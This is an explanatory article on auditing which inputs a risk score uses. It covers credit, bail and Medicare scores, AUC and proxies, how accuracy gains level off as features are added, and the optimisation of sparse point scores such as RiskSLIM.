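# Auditing the inputs of deployed risk scores as the number of features grows

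## What is a risk score, and what does it mean to audit its inputs?

A risk score is a number, computed from facts about a person or case, that estimates the chance of an outcome, such as a borrower defaulting or a patient having a stroke. Lenders, courts and hospitals use these scores to guide decisions. The practice is about a century old. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on computing short scores, traces it to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and demographics and used the points to estimate their chance of succeeding on parole.

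Many scores still look like that. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) reproduces the CHADS2 score for stroke risk, which gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9 percent, and a total of 6 means 18.2 percent. Other scores have far more inputs (the German credit bureau SCHUFA used 250 criteria before cutting them to 12), and some vendors keep the formula secret.

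Auditing a risk score's inputs means establishing which facts about a person actually go into it. For CHADS2 this takes a minute, because the whole formula is five lines long. It gets harder as the number of features (variables in the formula) grows, and harder still when nobody can follow the formula.

### A loan score with three questions

Suppose a lender gives each applicant

- 2 points for a missed payment in the past year,
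- 1 point for an account under two years old,
- 1 point for more than three recent credit applications.

The lender then sets the log-odds of default equal to the points minus 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. Turned back into a probability:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{points} - 3)}}$$

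| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

This is a sparse score, which uses a few features and whole-number points that anyone can add by hand. An applicant with a missed payment and a new account has 3 points and a risk of 50 percent. When the account turns two years old, the risk drops to 27 percent. A loan officer who knows that the missed payment was the bank's mistake can subtract its 2 points from the original 3, which lowers the risk to 12 percent. Ustun and Rudin list this kind of informed override as one reason people adopt such scores.

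The price is crudeness. An account 23 months old costs a point and one 25 months old costs nothing.

An additive model removes those cliffs. It replaces the points with curves, one per feature, and adds up their heights:

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + f_1(\text{months since a missed payment}) + f_2(\text{account age}) + f_3(\text{applications})$$

Each *f* is a shape function. The one for account age might start at 1.4 for a brand-new account, pass 0.6 at two years and flatten out near zero after six. A reader now needs a chart and a calculator, but can still see how much each fact counted against the applicant, and a given change in account age shifts the log-odds by the same amount for everybody. The curves are estimates, though. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) study a popular type of additive model, the explainable boosting machine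 (EBM). They write that putting error margins around its curves has required heavy computation, which makes it hard to know which features matter. Their method produces the margins with less computation.

A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might add 0.09 to the log-odds if the applicant has both a missed payment and a new account, add 0.04 for the missed payment alone, and subtract 0.02 otherwise. That tree is easy to follow, but three hundred of them split account age at dozens of points and combine it with other features each time. No single curve can then describe the effect of account age, because it depends on the rest of the applicant's file. The model is unreadable even if the lender publishes every tree, since a reader would still have to run it to learn how a new account affects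 a particular applicant's score.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) fitted logistic regression (the formula behind most point scores), an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and the boosted-tree program XGBoost to the same loan data and ranked the features by importance. The applicant's existing credit score came first in logistic regression and XGBoost, while the loan amount came first in the EBM. Each ranking used a different measure of importance, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves. Because there are several defensible ways to measure importance, an auditor can more reliably determine whether an input affects the score at all than how important it is.

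### Measuring accuracy with AUC

Most comparisons between such models use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. For example, suppose two of five past borrowers defaulted, and the toy score had given them 3 points and 1 point. The other three repaid, and had scores of 0, 0 and 2. Of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the score ranks the defaulter higher in all but one, the pair with 1 point for the defaulter and 2 for the repayer. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Standards in criminal justice are modest. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 statement from the company that sells the COMPAS score to American courts and jails, gives 0.70 as the increasingly accepted standard for a well-designed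 tool.

AUC needs a rule for ties, especially for short scores, which have few possible values. The usual convention counts a tied pair as half right, but the formula in Ustun and Rudin's paper gives it no credit. AUC also measures only ranking. If the lender changed "minus 3" to "minus 1", the stated risks would run from 27 to 95 percent, but neither the ranking nor the AUC would change. Calibration is a separate property that measures whether the stated risks match what happens.

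### Three things "the score uses age" can mean

Someone who says that a score uses age may mean that age is a supplied input, a field that the scoring system receives whether or not it affects the score. *9 Factors That Have No Influence on Your FICO® Scores*, from myFICO, the consumer site of the dominant American credit score, gives an example. It says that the date of birth appears on the credit report but age does not enter the score.

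A stronger claim is that age is a used input, meaning that for at least one possible record, changing the age and holding every other field fixed changes the score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a point system for decisions on release before trial, has a published list of factors, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* shows that age is treated differently in each of its three scores. Age is one of seven factors in the score for a new arrest, and it is absent from the score for failing to appear in court. In the score for a new violent arrest, being 20 or younger adds points only in combination with a current violent offence, so changing the age of a 19-year-old charged with shoplifting would not change that score. Age is still a used input to that score because changing it can change the score of someone charged with a violent offence.

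Some inputs are proxies, meaning that they carry information about an attribute that may itself be missing from the score. The toy score has no field for age, but young people tend to have newer accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) measured this effect in a credit model that Federal Reserve staff built from about 300,000 credit records matched to Social Security data. Length of credit history was a partial proxy for age. When the staff re-estimated the model so that its inputs could not act as proxies for age, younger people's scores fell and older people's rose, which is perhaps the opposite of what one would expect. Dropping length of credit history would also have removed useful information, because it predicted default independently of age.

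FICO states that its models never use variables that fair lending law prohibits, "or proxies", and gives race and national origin as examples. The Federal Reserve's result does not refute this, because it concerns a different model and FICO's examples do not include age. It does show that excluding age from a model's inputs settles little. Deleting a field before building the score rules out direct use but does not remove proxies. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) deleted age and number of dependents this way in two example credit scorecards. An auditor also cannot find a proxy for age by changing an applicant's age when the model does not take age as an input. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that tests for explicit use require the attribute to be an actual input.

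In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), a program counts as using a proxy only if some quantity it computes is strongly associated with the protected attribute and that quantity influences the output. Correlation alone would be too loose a standard, because nearly everything in a credit file correlates a little with age. A shop that could infer pregnancy from its customers' purchases, but chooses its advertisements based on purchases unrelated to pregnancy, is not using a proxy for pregnancy.

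### Why people want the list

Some people want to audit a risk score's inputs because the law forbids certain ones. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of the rules, American credit-scoring models must leave out race, national origin, sex and, to a limited extent, age.

Others worry about mistakes in the data. In the toy score, a wrongly recorded missed payment raises an applicant's score from 12 percent to 50 percent, and the applicant can catch the error only if they know that missed payments count. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point to documented cases of people who received wrong COMPAS scores because of errors in their criminal records and had no way to correct them after the decision. Data errors affect readable scores too, and the paper mentions one that led to the release of a man who then committed a murder,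 but they argue that errors are much harder to find in a complicated model.

An applicant whom a lender turns down also needs something to contest. Lenders give reasons, but a reason is weaker grounds for a challenge than an input because it can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains refusals by comparing the applicant with people who passed. When the comparison group was changed to passing applicants with a more similar record of late payments, heavy use of revolving credit became the leading factor, even though the applicant's file and the model had not changed.

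People sometimes also want to check what the vendor says. equivant, the vendor of COMPAS, called the widely repeated figure of 137 inputs an error. It said that most of those items are used to assess the person's needs and that the risk score has "six inputs only", but its statement does not list the six. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, write that the violence score uses up to 26 of the 137 items. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft study for a jail in New Mexico, counts five inputs for the violence score: current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering violence, noncompliance, and work and education.

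Most of this disagreement is about what to count as an input. The questionnaire collects 137 items, the three subscales use 26 of them, and the final formula has five features. However, the weights remain secret, and the published formula has already misled people. In that formula, the score depends linearly on age, which Rudin and her co-authors could not reconcile with scores from Florida. The company replied that the equation was only an informal description.

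### What an auditor can get hold of

An auditor with records-only access has past cases and their scores, such as a spreadsheet of old loan applicants, each with 0 to 4 points. With query access, the auditor can also make up an applicant and see the resulting score. With model access, the auditor has the formula and the data pipeline, which is the code that turns raw files into features.

The toy score counts "recent credit applications", so code in the pipeline has to decide what qualifies as one. myFICO's *What's not in my FICO® Scores* says that FICO leaves out consumers' requests to see their own reports, promotional requests from lenders, and requests from employers. An auditor who had the formula but not the counting code could not confirm these exclusions.

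The literature uses different names for these levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls query access "black-box" and full access to the model "white-box", and groups documentation, code and training data as "outside-the-box". Model access as defined here covers white-box access and part of the outside-the-box category. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, since it yields evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues in effect reply that query access is not enough, because there are too many possible inputs to cover, the findings depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the test can tune the model's answers to it. Both positions seem right to the extent that they answer different questions.

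How much access people have to a risk score's workings depends mostly on their position. Outside researchers can often only query a system, while internal teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Outside researchers studying COMPAS could not even query it, and worked from past scores published by the news organisation ProPublica. The company behind COMPAS says that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and logic, but Rudin and her co-authors point out that this does not include the person being scored.

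How much access helps an auditor depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the model's internals when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Sampling works well for estimating averages, such as those behind a group gap, but whether a score ever uses a given field is not a question about averages.

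### One example proves use, but not non-use

An auditor gives the toy score an applicant with no missed payments, an old account and three recent applications, and it returns 0 points and 5 percent. For the same applicant with four recent applications, it returns 1 point and 12 percent. This shows that the score uses the number of applications, and no later query can overturn that finding.

Now suppose the system also receives the date of birth, and the lender says that it is not used. The auditor changes it for this applicant, and the score does not change. But the formula might also add a point for applicants under 21 who have a missed payment, a new account and more than three applications. The three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and age affects the score in only one of them. The lender's claim covers every possible record, so a single combination the auditor did not check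 could make it false.

With three yes-or-no fields, the auditor can try all eight combinations at every age from 18 to 90 in 584 queries, which completes the audit if there are no other fields. With 30 yes-or-no fields, there are over a billion combinations for each age. An auditor who can read the formula needs no queries, because they can see whether it includes the date of birth.

Proving that a score uses an input is easier than proving that it doesn't, but one pair of queries proves use only if the formula and all the other fields stay fixed. If the lender updates the model or pulls a fresh credit file between the two queries, the jump from 5 to 12 percent may have nothing to do with the fourth application. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) studied systems with this problem, such as Google's advertising, which change between queries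 and which the analyst cannot reset. They proved that in this setting any method that ever reports use can be wrong, since a system whose outputs didn't depend on its inputs might have produced the same results. They proved a similar theorem for reports of non-use. For such systems they propose a statistical test, in which the analyst randomly assigns the two versions of the input many times and checks whether the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. This test can detect use, but they left non-use to future work.

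## How much accuracy do more features add?

Each feature that a lender adds to a score multiplies the number of records an auditor might have to try. Adding features usually makes the score more accurate, but the tenth feature tends to improve accuracy much less than the second, and the hundredth may not improve it measurably.

Extra features add little accuracy mainly because they overlap with those already in the score. From a single credit file, a lender can count late payments over the past six months, the past year and the past two years. All three counts predict default, but an applicant with three late payments in the past six months has at least three in the past two years, so the longer count adds little to the shorter one.

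### The arithmetic of overlapping features

The effect of overlap is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose a score has *k* features, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread among defaulters as among repayers. The defaulters' average is *d* standard deviations higher on every feature. Within each group, any two features have correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for identical ones. Because all the features are equally good, the best score is their sum.

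Summing *k* features puts the two groups' averages *kd* apart. The variance of the sum within each group is *k* from the features themselves, plus *r* for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives the squared separation between the groups:

$$s^2 = \frac{(kd)^2}{k + k(k-1)r} = \frac{k\,d^2}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If we pick a random defaulter and a random repayer, the difference between their scores also follows a normal distribution, with mean *s* and standard deviation √2 (in units of the spread within each group). The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

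$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With *d* = 0.5, which is a fairly weak feature, the results are:

| Number of features | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC if *r* = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| AUC if *r* = 0 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | 1 |

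Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between features greatly limits the gain from adding more. As *k* grows, the squared separation approaches *d*²/*r*, which is what 1/*r* unrelated features would give. At *r* = 0.2, this limit equals the squared separation from five unrelated features.

The source of a new feature therefore matters more than the number of features. For the lender with five features and an AUC of 0.72, a sixth feature of the same kind raises the AUC to 0.73. A sixth feature that is just as predictive but unrelated to the others, perhaps from a different kind of record, raises it to 0.75. Reaching 0.75 with features of the same kind as the first five would take seven or eight more.

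Real data break these assumptions. Features differ in strength, and developers usually add the strongest first, so a real curve often flattens sooner than the one in the table. Some features matter only in combination, which a plain sum misses. The formula also treats the best weights as known, but a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of past cases. Each extra weight adds some estimation error, and enough of them can make the score worse at predicting outcomes for new people.

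### Two features against 64

Bail decisions give a striking example of early flattening. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, used 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They had 64 features: 49 about the charges and 15 about the defendant. Their short score used only two of them, age and the number of earlier failures to appear:

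| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

For example, a court could release every defendant who scores below 10.5 points. A 35-year-old who has missed court twice scores 10 and would be released, while a 22-year-old who has missed court once scores 12 and would have to post bail. By the paper's estimate, this rule would release 84 percent of defendants instead of the actual 69 percent, and the share failing to appear would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent.

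The comparison model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000). It had access to all 64 features except race. At every release rate, the two-feature score performed nearly as well.

The researchers had to estimate how defendants whom judges did not release would have behaved if released, and judges may have noticed things that the data lack. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. The estimated failure rates typically moved by half a percentage point, or by about one point with tripled odds. The conclusion therefore seems fairly safe for this court, but it concerns a single outcome for which the data included past behaviour of exactly the same kind. Once a developer has that feature, the other 62 may not add much.

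The same team then tested short scores on 22 public datasets, including three on credit. The datasets had 11 to 93 features, 38 on average. Scores with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 reached a mean AUC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regression with every feature. The random forest with every feature reached 0.92.

That last gap, which Jung and colleagues describe as smaller than one might have thought, is not trivial. With an AUC of 0.87, the score puts 13 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8 percent for the forest, so the forest removes more than a third of the ranking errors.

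It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the extra features. Logistic regression gained almost nothing from them, which suggests that the forest did better because it could fit curved relationships and combinations of features. The comparison does not include a forest restricted to the same five features, which would have settled this.

The paper also explains why crude scores lose so little against the full linear model. Dropping features and rounding weights is roughly like adding random noise to the full score. If γ is the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the full score within each group, then

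$$\text{AUC}_{\text{short}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

On the 22 datasets, γ averaged 0.22 for five-feature scores. At that value, an AUC of 0.90 drops only to 0.88. The noise changes the order of people whose full scores were close, and rarely moves a very risky person below a very safe one.

The choice of datasets probably favours short scores. Jung and colleagues kept only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the given features, which excluded problems such as classifying images. This restriction makes sense for a paper on rules that people apply in their heads, but it leaves out the problems where hundreds of weak signals matter most.

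### What the COMPAS comparison can show

In the most famous claim of this kind, Dressel and Farid (2018) reported in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a simple linear predictor with two features is "nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137 features". The two features were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's own account of the work, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

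If equivant is right that the risk score has only six inputs, the study compared two features with six, so it is much weaker evidence about large numbers of features. equivant also objected that the study had no independent validation sample.

A later replication partly answers the second objection. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, fitted their own logistic regression to 6,214 defendants from the same Florida county and tested it on 1,000 others. The model used little more than age, sex, current charge and past arrests. Its predictions of rearrest within two years were correct for 68 percent of the test defendants, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. The test defendants came from the same county, so this doesn't show that the result would hold elsewhere.

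Even if we accept the result in full, it shows only that the additional inputs in COMPAS add little to its accuracy. A different model might gain more from them, or inputs that COMPAS lacks might be more useful. To find out how much accuracy extra features add, one has to fit the same kind of model with and without them.

Lin and colleagues did this with two other groups: 311 people under correctional supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern one. The short version of their data had age, sex and number of past arrests. The rich version had age, sex and ten ratings from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), an established risk assessment that covers areas such as criminal history, employment and substance use.

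The rich data barely improved the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, but the AUC of the logistic regression did rise. The results differ because reoffending was relatively rare, at 29 percent in the first group and 9 percent in the second. Suppose the extra facts raise one probationer's estimated risk from 8 to 30 percent and lower another's from 8 to 3 percent. The best yes-or-no guess is still "no" for both, so accuracy does not change, even though the probation office has learned a good deal about whom to supervise closely.

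With the rich data, the half of the probationers that the regression rated riskiest included 80 percent of those who later went back to prison. The LSI-R's own score captured 74 percent. Volunteers who read a description of the same facts, without feedback on their earlier guesses, captured 58 percent. Picking at random would capture 50 percent. The volunteers did about equally well with the short and the rich descriptions, so the additional facts substantially helped only the statistical model.

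This supports using more features, although the groups are small and the step is from three features to twelve. It is little evidence about the step from twelve to a hundred. It also shows that simple accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes, and a developer who relies on it may conclude too early that further features are useless.

### Thousands of variables, too few families

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, the largest test in social science of how well abundant data predicts outcomes. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, which researchers had collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, and the household's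 material hardship, eviction, job loss and job training. The organisers showed the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been held back.

The measure was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. An R² of 0 means the model is no better than predicting the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

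The organisers also fitted a benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement, at age nine, of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so a cleverer algorithm would probably not have helped much.

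A score with an R² of 0.05 can still be useful when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event. A score that correctly divided people into one half with a 2 percent risk of eviction and another half with a 10 percent risk would have an R² of only 0.03. Its AUC would be 0.68, close to the 0.70 that equivant cites as the standard for criminal justice tools. The small gap between the benchmark and the winners is therefore more telling than the low R², since both are evaluated on the same measure.

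Salganik and colleagues suggest that the 12,938 extra variables did not help because there are practical limits to how predictable such lives are. Sample size may also be part of the reason. The teams had outcomes for roughly 2,100 families to learn from, or about six variables per family, which makes a weak but real signal very hard to tell from a coincidence. The Challenge is good evidence that thousands of variables do not help at this sample size, but it does not show whether the same variables would help with two million families.

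### Millions of records and many weak signals

American health insurance provides records on that scale. Medicare, the public programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members whom it expects to cost more. It predicts the cost with the Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) score, a linear formula that adds up weights for age, sex and 115 categories of diagnosis. The score predicts cost rather than the chance of an event, but the question of how much accuracy more features add is the same.

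*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes Franklin, a competitor to HCC built from the records of 4.2 million people. Both models start from age, sex and diagnosis codes, but HCC ignores every code outside its 115 categories, whereas Franklin uses nearly all of them. Franklin places codes that tend to occur together close to one another, groups them into 250 clusters, and measures how closely a person's diagnoses match each cluster. The boosted-tree program XGBoost then predicts the next year's cost from these 250 features plus age and sex.

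| Measure | HCC | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the logarithm of cost | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Rank correlation of predicted and actual cost | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| R² for cost in dollars | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| Average error in dollars | 7,409 | 7,223 |
| Share of the cheapest fifth correctly identified | 35% | 60% |
| Share of the most expensive fifth correctly identified | 44% | 47% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call Franklin three times more accurate than HCC, but this is true only on the first line. That line is the most favourable to Franklin, because they trained it to predict the logarithm of cost, while HCC predicts dollars. In dollars, Franklin's average error is 2.5 percent lower than HCC's. But the rank correlation, which is the same with or without logarithms, improves a lot.

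Most of the improvement is among low-cost patients. Very high costs come largely from hospital stays, and only a fraction of the people with any given set of diagnoses are hospitalized in a given year. Adding more diagnosis features cannot identify which ones. The researchers suggest that earlier use of care, laboratory results and prescriptions might help. This fits the arithmetic above, because a new source of information can raise accuracy past the limit of what the old source can provide.

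Franklin and HCC differ in both model type and features, so the table alone doesn't show which made the difference. The roughly 47 percent of people with no diagnosis in any HCC category help separate the two effects, because HCC predicts their costs from age and sex alone. For this group, the rank correlation was 0.08 for HCC and 0.59 for Franklin. It is hard to believe that any model could raise the correlation that much using only age and sex, so the additional diagnoses must account for most of the gain. These are often ordinary conditions, such as urinary tract infections, that each predict next year's costs only weakly.

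A second Medicare study, *Cross-sectional analysis of accuracy versus interpretability in Medicare Advantage risk adjustment* (2026), compared traditional and machine-learning formulas on claims from 3.6 million people. Boosted trees predicted costs better, but the study describes the gain as modest, and the number of coefficients rose more than a thousandfold. This result is roughly in line with the dollar figures for Franklin.

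A curve of overall accuracy against the number of features could also look flat even when the added features matter to a small group of people. A feature for a rare disease is zero for nearly everybody, so it hardly changes accuracy over a whole population, but it may completely change the prediction for the few people who have the disease. TechTarget's *Machine learning algorithm improved risk adjustment models, study finds* reports on a different algorithm that predicted health spending better than the current American formula and avoided large underpayments for people with at least one rare diagnosis.

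Franklin takes the same raw fields as HCC, but many diagnosis codes that HCC receives and ignores can change Franklin's result, and the effect of each depends on the person's other diagnoses. Shenfeld and colleagues count this as a possible advantage, since insurers would find it harder to work out which extra codes raise their payments. This also makes it harder for an auditor to work out what a code does.

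### Plotting the curve for a particular score

The curve tends to flatten early when the features come from one source and overlap, when there are few past cases per feature, or when a previous instance of the same behaviour is already in the score. It keeps rising for longer when there are millions of cases and when the strongest features are blank for many people. These are only tendencies, and a developer with past cases can simply measure the curve:

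1. Set aside a test set of past cases, preferably the most recent ones, and leave it alone until the end.
2. Divide the remaining cases into ten parts. Train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until each part has served as the test.
3. In each round, pick the single best feature, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. Record the AUC with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 features and with all of them.
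4. Plot the average AUC against the number of features, along with its spread over the ten rounds. Choose the smallest number whose AUC is indistinguishable from the best.
5. Check that choice on the test set.

The third step goes wrong if the developer picks the features once, using all the cases, and only then divides the data. The test cases have then already influenced the choice, and the curve will overstate accuracy. Picking the best of many models has a similar but smaller effect, as Salganik and colleagues acknowledge for their winning entries, so the last step needs fresh cases.

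Jung and colleagues used forward selection, the one-at-a-time method in step three. Another option is the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. In *Exploring the use of machine learning for risk adjustment*, a study of older adults' health costs, the lasso kept only a subset of the patients' conditions and outperformed the other linear models.

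The curve is worth drawing twice, once for a readable model and once for boosted trees. If both flatten at the same level, the developer loses no accuracy by choosing the readable one. If the trees stay higher even with five features, the gain comes from nonlinear effects and interactions between features, and adding features to the readable model will not recover it. Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues designed a similar comparison for insurance claims, fitting linear regression and boosted trees, each with and without social indicators for the patient's postal area. Testing all four combinations separates the value of the algorithm from the value of the data, which the comparison of Franklin with HCC could not do.

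The formula from the start of this section can also give a rough estimate of the limit on accuracy before anyone collects more features. An observed AUC converts to a squared separation by *s*² = 2[Φ⁻¹(AUC)]². Under the formula's assumptions, *k*/*s*² plotted against *k* is a straight line with slope *r*/*d*², and the reciprocal of the slope is the largest squared separation that features of this kind can reach. In the example with *r* = 0.2, *k*/*s*² is 4 for one feature and 7.2 for five. The slope is 3.2/4 = 0.8, so the limit of *s*² is 1.25 and the limit of the AUC is 0.79, as in the table. For this estimate, the developer should add features in random order, because adding the strongest first makes the curve level off too early and the limit look too low.

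A second plot should measure how well the score serves the decision it is used for. An office that can supervise only a tenth of its probationers needs to know how many future offenders are in the top tenth of scores, and a lender needs to know its losses at its cut-off. There should be separate curves for people with thin files or rare conditions.

None of this settles how much accuracy an extra feature must add to be worth including. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers compare the improvement with what it takes to create, test and understand the more complex model. The Society of Actuaries' *Simplifying Risk Adjustment* raises the same question about health payments and lists some drawbacks of complexity: administrative work, methods too elaborate for insurers and doctors to keep up with, and overpayments to plans that invest in finding more diagnosis codes.

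## How is a score held to a few features, and what does that cost?

A developer who has settled on five features still has to decide which five, and how many points each one gets. Both decisions belong to a single optimisation problem. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of feature *j* for person *i*, and let $w_j$ be the points for that feature. Let $y_i$ be +1 if the person defaulted and −1 if not. With *n* past cases and a limit of *k* features, the developer wants to solve

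$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\left(w_0+\sum_j w_j x_{ij}\right)}\right)$$

where at most *k* of the $w_j$ differ from zero and each is a whole number, say from −5 to 5. The starting value $w_0$ is the "minus 3" of the toy loan score.

The formula averages the logistic loss, which for each person is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what happened. The toy score gave a defaulter with 4 points a 73 percent risk, for a loss of 0.31, and a defaulter with 1 point a 12 percent risk, for a loss of 2.13. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so a score with a low average loss tends to be well calibrated and to rank people well.

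Without the two restrictions, the problem is easy because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so a computer can go downhill until it reaches the bottom. The restrictions leave only scattered positions on the bowl. A developer can choose 5 features from 50 in about 2.1 million ways, and from 500 in about 255 billion ways. Each set of five allows 100,000 combinations of nonzero points. The problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

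### What goes wrong with rounding

The traditional shortcut is to fit a regression with decimal weights and round them. *FasterRisk* gives the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The strongest feature then counts the same as the third, and the fourth drops out even though its weight was more than half the third's. Doubling the weights before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions. The user still adds whole numbers, and the total is halved before it is converted to a risk. But infinitely many multipliers are possible, and the best one depends on the data.

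Those six weights came from a lasso, whose penalty on large weights had already distorted them. In the simplest case (a linear regression on unrelated features with equal spread), the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the weights are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, removing the third takes a shift of 0.5, which also reduces the others to 1.5 and 0.7. Getting from 50 features down to 5 takes a heavy penalty, so the remaining weights can end up far too small. The developer can refit them without the penalty, but it will still have influenced which features were kept. Some model sizes may also never appear, because a small change in the penalty can remove two features at once.

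Ustun and Rudin compared several methods on six public datasets, allowing at most five features and points from −5 to 5. The table gives the average AUC on test data.

| Outcome | Cases | Features | Plain rounding | All points ±1 | Pooled rounding | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 32,561 | 36 | 0.787 | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Breast cancer | 961 | 14 | 0.832 | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
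| Poisonous mushroom | 8,124 | 113 | 0.890 | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Rearrest after prison | 22,530 | 48 | 0.555 | 0.698 | 0.676 | 0.699 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| Account opened after a sales call | 41,188 | 57 | 0.574 | 0.715 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Plain rounding did badly because it kept deleting features. On the full sales-call data it rounded every weight to zero, so everybody got the same score. The pooled method fits 1,100 regressions with different penalties, rounds their weights, adjusts the points one at a time to reduce the loss, and keeps the best result. It matched or nearly matched RiskSLIM, the exact method described below, on four of the six datasets.

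Rounding a score's weights can make its risk estimates less accurate without much lowering its AUC, which measures only ranking. For rearrest, giving every chosen feature a weight of 1 or −1 ranked people almost as well as RiskSLIM did. But the simpler score's stated risks differed from the observed ones by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM. A court could still use the simpler score to rank people by risk, but not to decide whether someone falls below a 20 percent risk threshold for release.

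### Finding the best score and proving it

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin developed, searches for the best whole-number score and can prove that no other is better. The loss, plotted against the points given to each feature, forms a bowl. For any trial set of points, the program computes the loss and its slope, which define a plane that touches the bowl there and never rises above it. Several of these "cutting planes" roughly approximate the bowl from below, and a computer can minimise this approximation much faster than the loss itself.

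The search then works by elimination. Suppose the best score so far has a loss of 0.300, and the planes show that no score with 3 or more points for a missed payment can have a loss below 0.310. The program discards those scores without trying them. It splits up the remaining possibilities, adds a new plane whenever it finds a new whole-number candidate, and stops once nothing left could beat the best score. If time runs out first, the program reports the optimality gap, which is how far the loss might still fall, as a percentage.

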